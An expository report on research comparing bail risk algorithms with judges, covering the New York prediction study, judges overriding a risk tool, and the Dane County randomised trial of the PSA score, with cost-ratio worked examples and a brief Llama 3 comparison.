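Stevenson and Mayson found that people consider even short periods in jail a grave harm. They conclude that detention requires an extremely high risk of serious crime, and that no existing risk assessment tool can identify people who meet that standard. *Research roundup* (Nam-Sonenstein, 2024), written for a group that campaigns against mass incarceration, collects research that also suggests even short detention is harmful. Within a day of being detained, people's work starts to be disrupted and their risk of later arrest starts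 to rise, according to this research.

Survey answers are weak evidence for an exact ratio. Many people have never been in jail or suffered a serious assault, and a crime also frightens people other than its victim. Some would also give a defendant's suffering less weight than a victim's, but Stevenson and Mayson argue that a court may not discount the harm to the person it detains, because the law forbids punishment before trial.

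The Philadelphia researchers suggested intervention programmes and probation with home visits as alternatives to jail after a high-risk forecast. These would make a false alarm much less harmful. A forecast too weak to justify a month in jail may be strong enough to justify a weekly visit, provided the visits protect the victim.

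## Bail algorithms compared with judges

The Philadelphia study built officials' cost ratio into a forecast but did not compare the forecasts with magistrates' decisions. Other researchers have made that comparison for bail. Defenders of judges can argue that judges make more mistakes than an algorithm but fewer of the most serious ones. Researchers can partly test this argument with court records, which distinguish a missed court date from an arrest for robbery.

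### New York City

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) used records of arrests in New York City between November 2008 and November 2013. In about 758,000 of these cases, a judge had to decide whether to release the defendant before trial. Judges released 73.6% of these defendants. The rest stayed in jail, including those who could not pay bail. Of those released, about 15% failed to appear in court, 26% were rearrested and 3.7% were rearrested for a violent crime.

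New York law required judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would fail to appear in court, so the researchers trained their algorithm to predict that risk. They call failure to appear "crime" for short, which makes their main results sound more serious than they are. The algorithm combines many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. It uses the defendant's age, current charges and criminal record, but not race.

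Judges released 48.5% of the defendants whom the algorithm put in the riskiest 1%. Of those they released, 56.3% failed to appear. Judges may have underestimated the risk, or they may have known it was high and disliked jailing people. They may also have correctly picked out the safer half, in which case the people they jailed were even riskier than the algorithm predicted.

The judges received a release recommendation from a short checklist, so the comparison is between a much more sophisticated algorithm and judges who had a simple aid.

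### Using lenient judges to fill in missing outcomes

Selective labels make it hard to score an algorithm that would release people whom judges jailed. Kleinberg and colleagues reduced the problem by using differences in leniency between judges. New York courts assign cases largely by schedule, so judges who work similar shifts in the same courthouse see similar defendants, yet some release many more than others.

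Suppose that lenient judges release 850 of 1,000 defendants, and 130 of those released fail to appear. Stricter judges with similar defendants release 750 of 1,000, and 105 of those fail to appear. The stricter judges jail 100 more people and prevent 25 failures to appear. Suppose an algorithm instead jails the 100 people it considers riskiest among the 850 whom the lenient judges released. Because all 850 were released, we know which of them failed to appear. If 45 of those 100 did, the algorithm would have prevented 45 failures to appear with the same number of extra detentions.

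The stricter judges in this example raise 75 false alarms to avoid 25 misses, so their extra detentions reduce weighted error only if k is above 3. The algorithm raises 55 false alarms to avoid 45 misses, which reduces weighted error if k is above about 1.2.

In the real data, too, the algorithm avoided more misses than the stricter judges for the same number of extra detentions. The extra people the stricter judges jailed came from the whole range of predicted risk, not only from the riskiest people whom lenient judges release.

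This method can only add detentions to a lenient judge's decisions, so it cannot show what would happen if the algorithm released someone the judge had jailed. To simulate replacing judges completely, the researchers assumed that jailed defendants would have behaved like released defendants with the same recorded characteristics. The table converts the simulation's results into approximate numbers per 1,000 defendants.

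| | Judges | Algorithm, same number jailed | Algorithm, same number of misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| People jailed | 264 | 264 | 153 |
| Misses (failures to appear) | 113 | 85 | 113 |
| Change in false alarms | – | −28 | −111 |

Compared with judges, the algorithm reduced failures to appear by 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or reduced the number of people jailed by 41.9% with the same number of failures to appear.

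The false alarms are calculated from the other two rows, by the same subtraction as in the earlier example of judges with and without AI. With the same number of people jailed, the algorithm makes fewer errors of both kinds, so its error cost is lower than the judges' at every k. The ratio affects only how a city should use the improvement. Jailing the same number of people lowers the error cost by 28k + 28, while jailing fewer people and keeping the number of misses the same lowers it by 111, so someone whose k is below about 3 should prefer to jail fewer people.

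### Omitted payoff bias

An algorithm that predicts one outcome may look better than a judge only because the comparison leaves out other outcomes the judge cares about. Kleinberg and colleagues call this omitted payoff bias. For example, a judge might do worse than the algorithm at preventing missed court dates because the judge is also trying to prevent something else.

Suppose an algorithm and a judge jail the same number of people, and the algorithm's choices lead to 30 fewer missed court dates but two more violent crimes. The algorithm does better if we count only missed court dates. But leaving false alarms aside, anyone who thinks a violent crime is more than 15 times as bad as a missed court date should prefer the judge.

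To test for this, the researchers checked how their release rule would affect other outcomes. With the number of people in jail unchanged, rearrests fell, and so did rearrests for violent crime and for the most serious crimes (murder, rape and robbery). They also trained versions of the algorithm to predict these outcomes directly. The algorithm still did better than the judges in every category, partly because people who are likely to miss court are also more likely to be rearrested.

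This result matters more for a cost-weighted comparison than the 24.7%. If the same number of people are in jail, the change in harm from misses is

w₁ × change in missed court dates + w₂ × change in nonviolent crimes + w₃ × change in violent crimes.

When all three changes are reductions, the total falls for any positive weights. Making w₃ a thousand times as large as w₁, to give severe errors more weight, only increases the algorithm's advantage over the judges in this simulation.

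Judges might also accept more misses to avoid jailing a disproportionate number of Black and Hispanic defendants. The researchers tested this by constraining the algorithm's choices while keeping the overall release rate the same.

| Release rule | Black or Hispanic share of people jailed | Fall in failures to appear |
|---|---|---|
| Judges | 89% | – |
| Algorithm, no constraint | 90% | 24.7% |
| Algorithm, same shares as judges | 89% | 24.6% |
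| Algorithm, equal release rates for all groups | 82% | 23.0% |

Equal release rates across racial groups reduced the improvement by less than two percentage points, so concern for racial balance cannot explain why the judges had more misses.

However, these shares do not show whether a rule treats equally risky people alike. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, used differences between judges to estimate the average risk of white and Black defendants in New York City. They found that about two-thirds of the gap between the two groups' release rates remained after accounting for differences in risk. Algorithms can have the same fault even if they never use race, since Black and white defendants who pose the same risk may have different criminal records. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2024) built algorithms for New York that eliminated this form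 of discrimination by correcting for such differences.

### The people every judge jails

The weakest point in the New York simulation is its assumption about jailed defendants. A man with a short criminal record might threaten to kill a witness during his hearing. Even the most lenient judge would jail him, so the data would contain no released defendant who had done the same thing. The algorithm, which uses only the short record, would release him.

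A few such people could cancel out the algorithm's apparent benefit. On the figures above, judges' releases lead to about 27 violent rearrests per 1,000 defendants. If the algorithm appeared to reduce these by 10%, it would prevent about three. But suppose that five people per 1,000 make credible threats that are missing from the algorithm's data. If it releases four of them and three commit a violent crime, the whole reduction disappears. These numbers are invented, and the records cannot show how close they are to the truth.

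The comparison with stricter judges avoids this assumption because the algorithm never releases anyone whom a lenient judge jailed. But it tests the algorithm only on defendants whom a lenient judge has already released. It is therefore stronger evidence for letting an algorithm choose which additional people to jail than for removing judges altogether.

Kleinberg and colleagues looked for signs that judges have useful knowledge of this kind. They trained a second algorithm to predict what a judge would decide, instead of what a defendant would do. This "predicted judge" used only recorded facts, not a defendant's manner, a lawyer's argument or anything else that happened in the courtroom. It produced better results than the judges' real decisions. Whatever else judges were responding to made their decisions worse on average, though it could still have helped in a few cases or for a few judges.

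### Judges who overrule a tool

Courts rarely let an algorithm decide alone, so the practical question is usually whether judges improve on its recommendations. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025) studied this question in a large, unnamed mid-Atlantic city whose judges have had a risk tool since the mid-2000s. They examined the version used from 2016 until early 2020.

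The tool adds up points for facts such as age at first arrest and number of previous convictions. It gives each defendant two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of failing to appear and one for the risk of a new arrest. It recommends release in about 84% of cases, often with regular check-ins by phone or in person. Although the tool is simple, its scores predict misconduct about as well as an algorithm of the type used in the New York study.

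Judges see the scores, the recommendation and some information the tool does not use, including a detailed description of the charges. In about 10% of cases, a pretrial services officer also notes an aggravating factor, usually a perceived threat to the community. Judges can follow the recommendation or override it.

A judge may override the tool because they want to release more or fewer people, or because they disagree about who is dangerous. Only overrides of the second kind test how well the judge predicts risk. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the tool at that judge's own release rate. If a judge releases 750 of 1,000 defendants, the tool's release group is the 750 with the lowest risk scores. Matching the rates also answers the objection that a person may seem to improve on an AI only because the AI's threshold was set badly.

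The selective labels problem arises again because the judge jailed some of the 750 lowest-scoring defendants. The city assigns judges to cases almost at random, so the researchers could estimate the missing outcomes from other judges' decisions. Suppose one judge releases 80% of low-scoring defendants, and 12% of those released commit misconduct (they fail to appear or are arrested again). A second judge releases 90%, and 13% of those released commit misconduct. A linear extrapolation suggests that the rate would be 14% if a judge released all of them. If the rate is 16.4% among the 750 defendants the judge actually released, the judge has done 2.4 percentage points worse than the tool.

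In the real data, overrides raised misconduct among released defendants by an average of 2.4 points, or about 15%, according to Angelova and colleagues' 2023 working paper. In the example, this means 18 more misses per 1,000 defendants. Because the number of people in jail is the same, there are also 18 more false alarms, for a total error cost of 18 × (k + 1). The cost is 36 at k = 1 and 198 at k = 10. A higher k makes the average judge's overrides look worse, which is the opposite of what defenders of human oversight usually expect.

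About 90% of judges did worse than the tool when they overrode it, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of judges would have done better by choosing their overrides at random. Angelova and colleagues report in the journal version that the judges who did better than the tool improved fairness as well as accuracy.

The result depends on extending the line beyond the judges' actual release rates. Differently shaped lines gave similar results, as did a more cautious method that extends the line only as far as the most lenient judge's release rate and puts bounds on the rest. Without the random assignment, the data would be compatible with anywhere from 0% to 98% of judges doing worse than the tool.

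### What the better judges did differently

The two groups of judges overrode the tool about equally often and for defendants who looked similar on paper. The groups also had similar demographics, political affiliations and years of experience, but the better judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

The better and weaker judges seem to differ mainly in how they used information that the tool lacks. Angelova and colleagues repeated the predicted-judge test for each group, comparing the judges' decisions with a statistical prediction of those decisions. The better judges outperformed the prediction, so what they noticed beyond the recorded facts was useful. The weaker judges did worse than the prediction, as New York judges did on average.

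The weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicts little, and too little to the aggravating factors that pretrial officers had noted. They also set money bail more often, which can let a dangerous defendant with savings go free while a harmless one without savings stays in jail. The better judges more often ordered conditions such as counselling or addiction treatment. In a survey, they gave more importance to a defendant's mental health, substance abuse and finances, while the weaker judges gave more importance to demographic factors such as race.

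After hearing the case of a defendant arrested for a serious violent offence while on pretrial release, the weaker judges jailed more low-risk defendants in later cases. They behaved as though k had suddenly risen, but there was no detectable fall in misconduct among the defendants they released.

### Calculating the cost judge by judge

Because some judges help and most do not, a court should calculate expected cost separately for each judge and keep severe errors separate from minor ones. The table shows three invented judges with 1,000 cases each. Each figure is the difference between the judge's result and that of the tool alone at the same release rate. A missed court date counts as much as one unnecessary detention, and the last two columns weight a violent crime at 10 and 100 times that.

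| | Missed court dates | Violent crimes | False alarms | Change in harm, violent crime = 10 | Change in harm, violent crime = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | +20 | +1 | +21 | +51 | +141 |
| Judge B | +20 | −1 | +19 | +29 | −61 |
| Judge C | −10 | −1 | −11 | −31 | −121 |
| All three | +30 | −1 | +29 | +49 | −41 |

Judge B makes more mistakes than the tool but prevents a severe one, so keeping Judge B is worthwhile if a violent crime is more than 39 times as bad as a missed court date. The referee of the meta-analysis had this kind of decision-maker in mind. If a violent crime is weighted at 10 times a missed court date, the total favors banning overrides, which would lose Judge C's contribution. The total favors allowing all overrides at a weight of 100, although Judge A does harm at any weight.

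Real judges like Judge B may be uncommon. The results were similar when Angelova and colleagues counted only new violent crimes or weighted each type of misconduct by its estimated cost to society. As in New York, the typical judge did not make up for ordinary mistakes by preventing the worst ones.

The researchers conclude that no single policy on overrides suits every judge. A court could let the better judges override the tool freely and require the others to follow it or explain their overrides to a colleague. The findings also support training judges, for example to consider what a defendant can afford before setting bail.

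A court needs enough cases to tell the judges apart. If the misconduct rate is about 16% and the tool's rate is known exactly, detecting a 2.4-point gap between a judge and the tool with 80% power takes about 1,800 released defendants per judge. At New York's 3.7% rate of violent rearrest, detecting a gap of the same relative size takes about 9,000. A court could therefore identify judges who are poor at predicting ordinary misconduct long before it could identify those who are good at preventing violence.

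### Arrests as a measure of harm

Both studies rely on police and court records, which measure crime imperfectly because police arrest some innocent people and never catch many offenders. A released defendant who frightens a victim into silence may have done serious harm but is counted as a success in the data.

Uneven policing can also bias the comparison. If police patrol one neighbourhood more heavily, its residents will have longer arrest records and more rearrests for the same behaviour. A tool that learns from arrests rates them as riskier, and an evaluation that counts arrests then gives the tool a better score for jailing them. A judge who rightly discounts a string of minor arrests looks less accurate. The main New York result is less open to this objection because it is based on failures to appear, which depend less on policing, but many missed court dates do little harm.

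Some false alarms also do more harm than others. Jailing a single parent usually does more damage than jailing someone without dependants, so two rules that jail the same number of people may do very different amounts of harm. Angelova and colleagues reply that the law in the city they studied allows judges to consider only the risk of misconduct. They also found similar results within groups defined by race, age, education and severity of charge. They accept that a judge may do worse than the tool because the judge is pursuing other aims, rather than predicting poorly. Such a judge departs from the legal mandate, but a broader measure of cost might count some of those decisions as improvements.

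Researchers can also test whether any reasonable set of priorities could explain a judge's choices. A judge who applies one cost ratio should release people below a single level of risk and jail those above it. Suppose 40% of the people a judge releases from one group fail to appear, while other judges' records show that at most 30% of those the judge jails from another group would have. No single cost ratio can justify both decisions. The economist Ashesh Rambachan developed a test like this and applied it to the New York data. Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions?* reports that at least 20% of judges made systematic prediction mistakes.

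This is much lower than 90%, but the two figures measure different things. Rambachan's method counts a judge only if the data rule out other explanations, such as unusual priorities or useful private information, whereas Angelova and colleagues count every judge whose choices led to more misconduct than the tool's. Rambachan also found that replacing judges entirely would have "ambiguous effects that depend on the policy maker's objective", according to a quotation from the paper in Courthouse News. An algorithm may correct the judges' clearest mistakes and still do worse than they do in other cases, if its errors are weighed using a different cost ratio.

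A recommendation can also change how judges weigh errors. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) compares Kentucky bail cases with and without a recommendation. Lenient recommendations raised the share of lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. One explanation is that a judge who follows the recommendation is blamed less if a released defendant commits a crime.

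Suppose a judge acts as though k were 9, partly from fear of blame, and so jails anyone with a risk above 10%. If a lenient recommendation halves the weight the judge gives a miss, k falls to 4.5 and the threshold rises to about 18%. The judge then releases more people without predicting their behaviour any better. This can reduce expected cost only if the judge's original ratio was higher than the public's.

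The override study cannot measure this effect because every judge in it had the tool. It compares judges using the AI with the AI alone, not with the same judges deciding without a recommendation. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) uses a randomised trial to compare judges' decisions with and without AI recommendations.

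## The randomised trial of a risk score in Dane County

Ben-Michael and colleagues used a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, to compare a judge alone, a judge with a risk score and the score alone. The score made little difference to the judge's errors, and following the score alone would have led to more unnecessary bail than the judge set.

### The score, the decision and the trial

The score is the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which is AI only in the broad sense of a data-driven algorithm. Like the tool that Angelova and colleagues studied, it adds up points to rate the risks of missing court and of a new arrest from 1 to 6. It uses nine facts about the defendant, which do not include race or gender. It also gives a yes-or-no flag for violence, as Greiner, Halen and colleagues (2020) explain in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System*.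 A second formula, which each county adapts to its own policies and resources, turns these results into a recommendation.

In Dane County, the recommendation is for either a signature bond or cash bail. A defendant on a signature bond can leave jail without paying anything, while one on cash bail must first deposit money with the court. According to the Dane County Community Justice Council's *Pretrial Subcommittee Initiatives*, a Wisconsin court cannot detain anyone without naming an amount that would secure release. Cash bail is therefore not the same as detention, and some defendants pay and go home. Some defendants with signature bonds stay in jail because another authority, such as immigration, has asked the jail to hold them.

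The trial ran from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. The judge (in Dane County, a court commissioner) received a printout of the score and recommendation in a random half of first hearings and decided without it in the other half. Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed 1,891 first-arrest cases from the interim data, which cover about 40% of the trial's cases. Police arrested 25% of these defendants for a new crime and 5% for a violent one, and 18% missed a court date.

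The next table compares the judge's decisions with the recommendations, which the researchers could calculate even where the judge never saw them.

| | Judge alone | Judge with score |
|---|---|---|
| Judge and score both choose a signature bond | 510 | 543 |
| Judge chooses a signature bond, score recommends cash bail | 195 | 162 |
| Judge chooses cash bail, score recommends a signature bond | 89 | 70 |
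| Judge and score both choose cash bail | 149 | 173 |
| All cases | 943 | 948 |

The judge disagreed with the score in 30% of cases without seeing it and in 24% after seeing it, so seeing the score had some influence. It hardly changed how often the judge set cash bail, which was about 25% of cases in both groups. Following the score alone would have meant setting cash bail in about 36% of cases.

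### Classification risk

To compare the three arrangements, the researchers use a weighted error measure that they call classification risk:

classification risk = false negative proportion + ℓ × false positive proportion.

Both proportions are shares of all cases. A false negative is a signature bond for someone who then commits a new crime. A false positive is cash bail for someone who would have committed no new crime on a signature bond. The loss ratio ℓ is the cost of a false positive divided by the cost of a false negative, which is the inverse of k. Multiplying classification risk by k gives the expected cost used throughout this report. If 15% of decisions are false negatives and 20% are false positives, then at k = 2 (ℓ = 0.5) the classification risk is 0.25 and the expected cost is 0.50 false alarms per case.

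### Comparing the judge with and without the score

Because of selective labels, we can't count the false positives in each group, but random assignment still lets us work out the difference between the groups, as the invented numbers in this table show.

| Per 1,000 defendants | Judge alone | Judge with score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, new crime (misses) | 180 | 175 | −5 |
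| Signature bond, no new crime | 570 | 585 | +15 |
| Cash bail | 250 | 240 | −10 |
| False alarms, if 200 of the 1,000 would offend on a signature bond | 230 | 215 | −15 |
| False alarms, if 300 would | 130 | 115 | −15 |

The first three rows come from court records. If 200 of the 1,000 would offend on a signature bond, 800 would not. The judge alone gave 570 of those 800 a signature bond and the other 230 unnecessary cash bail.

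The right figure is unknown. If it is 200, the judge alone made 410 errors, and if it is 300, the judge alone made 310. But the figure is the same for both groups, apart from chance, so whatever it is, the score removes 5 misses and 15 false alarms, which lowers the total error cost by 5k + 15.

The method assumes that the score affects defendants only through the judge's decision. But the lawyers on both sides also received the printout, so some defendants could have heard about their scores and behaved differently. The method also assumes that seeing one defendant's score does not change how the judge treats the next defendant. Ben-Michael and colleagues limited the analysis to first arrests to make this second assumption more plausible.

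### Why the score alone can only be bounded

No defendant in the trial went free on the score's recommendation alone, so the subtraction has nothing to work with. But rearranging the error cost leaves only one unknown. For a fixed number of cash bails, each extra miss means that one less future offender is on cash bail, and so one more harmless person is. Compared with the judge alone, the score therefore changes the total error cost by

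(k + 1) × change in misses + change in cash bails.

The change in cash bails is known, because the researchers can calculate the recommendation for everyone. Only the score's misses are uncertain.

Suppose the score would put 350 of the 1,000 defendants on cash bail and 650 on signature bonds. Of those 650, the judge alone gave signature bonds to 560, of whom 120 committed a new crime. The judge put the other 90 on cash bail, so the score would have had between 120 and 210 misses.

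The other half of the trial can narrow this range. Suppose judges with the score gave signature bonds to 580 of the 650, of whom 122 committed a new crime and 458 did not. The score then has at least 122 misses and at most 192, since 458 of the 650 did not commit a new crime. The table compares the score with the judge alone, who had 180 misses and 250 cash bails. A positive number means the judge alone has the lower error cost.

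| Score's misses | k = 0.5 | k = 1 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 122, the fewest possible | +13 | −16 | −538 |
| 192, the most possible | +118 | +124 | +232 |

At k = 0.5, the judge does better even if the score has as few misses as the data allow. At k = 1 and k = 10, either could be better. The score can't be shown to be better at any value of k in this example, because it leads to more cash bail than the judge does and might also have more misses.

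The calculation leaves out the judge's time. At k = 0.5, the judge's smallest possible advantage is 13 false alarms per 1,000 cases, or 0.013 per case. Including the judge is therefore certain to be worthwhile only if the judge's time for each hearing counts for less than 0.013 false alarms.

### What the trial found

Seeing the score did not significantly change the judge's misses, false alarms or total errors for new crimes, violent crimes or missed court dates. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) reports that an earlier analysis of the trial also found little overall effect, although decisions about women became more lenient.

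The trial could have missed a small effect on the worst errors. With about 945 cases in each group and arrests for violent crime in 5% of them, the margin of error on the difference between groups is roughly 2 percentage points, or 20 violent crimes per 1,000 defendants. At k = 10, those 20 crimes would be as bad as 200 unnecessary cash bails.

The score alone would have produced substantially more false alarms than the judge, but its misses did not differ significantly from the judge's. To find out at which loss ratios this matters, Ben-Michael and colleagues tested every ratio from 0.01 to 100 and recorded which arrangement the data favoured. The next table includes figures for violent crime and missed court dates from a 2024 version of the paper.

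| Outcome to prevent | Judge alone preferred when ℓ is at least | Equivalent k |
|---|---|---|
| Any new crime | 1.78 | 0.56 or less |
| Missed court date | 1.63 | 0.61 or less |
| New violent crime | 0.35 | 2.9 or less |

Above these values of k, the data do not show which is better. They did not favour the score alone at any ratio tested.

For new crimes in general, the judge is clearly preferable only if one considers an unnecessary cash bail at least 1.78 times as bad as a release that leads to a new crime. Blackstone's ratio of 0.1 meets that condition, but the ratio of 1 that arraignment officials provisionally chose elsewhere does not. For violent crime, the judge remains preferable up to a k of 2.9, but the ratios of 8 and 10 from the Philadelphia work lie well inside the uncertain range.

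The paper's abstract goes further, stating that replacing the judge with algorithms "yields worse classification performance". For new crimes, the results show this for false alarms but not for total errors, since k = 1 falls in the uncertain range. Among non-white defendants, the score alone did make significantly more errors in total. For white defendants and for women, the choice between judge and score was unclear at every ratio.

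The real counts show why the result is so sensitive to k. Per 1,000 defendants, the score would have moved 207 from a signature bond to cash bail and 94 from cash bail to a signature bond, a net increase of about 112 cash bails. At k = 1, the score would have to prevent 56 misses to offset this increase. That would require 27% of the 207 to commit a new crime on a signature bond, even if none of the 94 did. The overall rate of new crime was 25%, so the score could plausibly break even, but the 94 moved to a signature bond make this hard to confirm.

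The AI was not more accurate than the judge in Dane County, so the trial is not an example of a person who makes more mistakes than an AI but fewer of the worst ones. The error that the judge avoided was needless bail, and whether that error is severe depends on what happens to people who cannot pay. Cash bail might mean that one defendant temporarily loses the use of $200 and another spends several weeks in jail. The analysis gives both outcomes the same weight, although people regard even short periods in jail as a grave harm.

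Part of the judge's advantage may also come from the county's choice of threshold. The formula recommended cash bail in 36% of cases and the judge set it in 25%, and a more lenient formula would have produced fewer false alarms. Angelova and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing each judge with the tool at the same release rate. Ben-Michael and colleagues do not report that comparison, so their result applies to the recommendations the county used and does not show how well the score ranks defendants.

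They also set k to 1 and searched for a delegation rule, meaning the combinations of scores at which a judge should see the recommendation and those at which the judge should simply follow it. Both sets included only defendants with the violence flag and fairly high scores for missing court and new crime. The gains were tiny. Showing the score only in those cases lowered the share of wrong decisions by 1 percentage point compared with never showing it. The rule for following the score was deliberately cautious, since it replaced the judge only where the score would do better even in the worst case the data allowed. A court that required equally strong evidence for relying on the judge and for relying on the score might follow the score more often.

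### The comparison with Llama 3

The method needs only a recommendation for each past case, so it can evaluate an AI that was not part of the trial. Ben-Michael and colleagues gave the PSA's inputs to Llama 3, an open large language model, and asked it to choose between release and cash bail. Like the PSA, Llama 3 would have imposed substantially more unnecessary cash bail than the judge, with no significant difference in misses.

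The researchers had run the comparison by October 2024 using Llama 3, which is now an old model, so the result is no guide to what current models would do. Their simple prompt told the model to release the defendant if the risk of unnecessary incarceration was "too high", and to set cash bail if the risks of missed court dates and new crimes were too high. It gave no cost ratio or local crime rates, so the threshold was left to the model. If the researchers had asked for a probability instead, they could have set a threshold for each k. They have published the data, so anyone could repeat the comparison with a newer model on the same 1,891 cases. The range of possible results would still be wide wherever the model released people whom the judge had put on cash bail.

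### The final results

The researchers describe their analysis of the interim data as an illustration of the method. The trial's final results, which cover all 30 months, had already appeared in January 2024. In *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, Danser, Greiner and colleagues (2024) report that the score changed decisions modestly in the direction it recommended. Among defendants with a new-crime score of 5 out of 6, 45% received signature bonds when the judge had the score and 58% when the judge did not. Most of the difference was in cash bail of $500 or less.

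These changes had no detectable effect on later outcomes. Police arrested 28% of defendants for a new crime when the judge had the score and 27% when the judge did not. Violent crime, missed court dates, days in jail and measures of racial fairness also did not differ significantly. The report does not compare the judge with the score alone, so the interim analysis is still the trial's only evidence on that comparison.

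Danser and colleagues offer two explanations, which they call best guesses. One is that the score sorted defendants poorly. Among defendants who spent at least a day out of jail, those with high scores for missing court missed it only slightly more often than those with low scores. This problem may be local to Dane County. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research, which works with courts on pretrial reform, describes a study in Fulton County, Georgia, in which defendants with higher scores had significantly more missed court dates and new arrests. However, a statistically significant relationship can still be too weak to improve many decisions.

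Their other explanation is that bail itself had very little effect on defendants' behaviour. They estimate that only about 5% of defendants would misbehave on a signature bond but not on cash bail, and that the rest would behave the same way under either. If so, even a perfect forecast could have prevented few crimes.

This affects the choice of k, because classification risk counts cash bail for a future offender as a correct decision even if the person pays, is released and commits the crime anyway. Suppose a quarter of defendants would commit a new crime on a signature bond, and cash bail would stop a fifth of those, or 5% of all defendants. Suppose also that someone considers a new crime 10 times as bad as being put on cash bail. If cash bail always prevented the crime, the net harm of a miss would be 10 − 1 = 9, because a signature bond spares the defendant cash bail, and k would be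 9. If cash bail prevents only one crime in five, the net harm of a miss is 0.2 × 10 − 1 = 1, and k is 1.

On the same assumptions, k is below 0.56 for anyone who thinks a new crime is less than about 8 times as bad as cash bail. The trial therefore favours the judge over the score for a much wider range of opinion than the ratio of 1.78 suggests. The weakest assumption is that bail works equally well on everyone who would offend, including the people on whom the judge and the score disagree.

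Before the trial's results were available, Clark-Bernhardt (2019) announced in *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance* that the court would print the score for all eligible defendants in custody from January 2020. Commissioners may still use the score but need not follow it, according to the Dane County Community Justice Council's *2024 Year in Review*.

### Losses that depend on both possible outcomes

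If bail changes only some people's behaviour, a judge may want to treat releasing them as a worse mistake than releasing someone whom bail would not have stopped. Statisticians who studied the trial divide defendants into three types. Safe defendants commit no crime under either bail decision, risky ones commit one under either, and preventable ones commit one only on a signature bond. Classification risk cannot distinguish risky from preventable defendants, because it depends only on how each person would behave on a signature bond. Ben-Michael and colleagues call this an important limitation.

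*Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss* (Koch and Imai, 2025) studies losses that depend on what would have happened under every option. In medicine, for example, a doctor may believe that killing a patient with a treatment is worse than failing to save one by withholding it. To apply that belief, the doctor has to know whether a patient who died after treatment would have lived without it.

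Nobody ever sees how the same person would behave both on release and under supervision, such as electronic monitoring. Suppose 45% of defendants commit a crime if released and 30% do so under supervision. Supervision may stop 15% of defendants from offending and cause nobody to offend. But the same two rates would also appear if supervision stopped 45% from offending and caused a different 30% to offend. A loss with a special penalty for failing to stop a preventable crime would be very different in the two cases, and no amount of data on released and supervised defendants could distinguish them.

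Koch and Imai prove that differences in expected loss between two policies are measurable if and only if the loss is additive, meaning that it is a sum of separate terms for each possible outcome, with no term that depends on the decision and two outcomes in combination. The proof assumes that recorded facts explain the decisions apart from chance, and that every option is possible for every kind of defendant. When the outcome is simply crime or no crime, any loss becomes measurable if stricter treatment never causes a crime. In the example, supervision would then stop exactly 15%.

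With only two options, an additive loss adds nothing in practice, because it always ranks policies in the same order as some ordinary loss that depends only on the decision and what followed. Classification risk, for example, gives the same ranking as a loss of k + 1 for each miss and 1 for each cash bail, so ranking policies by it doesn't require knowing how people on cash bail would have behaved without it.

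With three options, the decision with the lowest loss can depend on which of the two kinds of loss is used. Suppose both losses count a crime as 10, supervision as 1 and detention as 3.5, and that detention prevents all crime. The additive loss adds another 2 for each detained person who would have committed no crime if released without supervision. The table applies both losses to two invented groups of defendants.

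| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Would offend if released | 45% | 80% |
| Would offend if supervised | 30% | 30% |
| Cost of release | 4.5 | 8.0 |
| Cost of supervision | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Cost of detention, ordinary loss | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Cost of detention, additive loss | 4.6 | 3.9 |

Under the ordinary loss, detention is the better choice for both groups. Under the additive loss, supervision is better for Group 1, where 55% of the people detained would have been harmless if released, and detention is better for Group 2, where only 20% would have been. No ordinary loss can produce this difference, because each choice leads to the same results in both groups.

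A companion paper, *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026), argues that a judge can care about outcomes that never happened and still have consistent preferences. Such preferences satisfy a generalised form of the standard axioms of rational choice, so the judge need not prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. This does not make the extra penalty right, and an official would still have to choose its size.

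Using these losses on bail records also requires assuming that the record contains everything that influenced the judge. That assumption is hard to defend for a live hearing. A related trial of the same score in four Utah counties comes closer to meeting it. According to *Triage Score* (2026), judges there made the first release decision from an electronic file without a hearing, and the researchers could see everything in the file that the judge saw.
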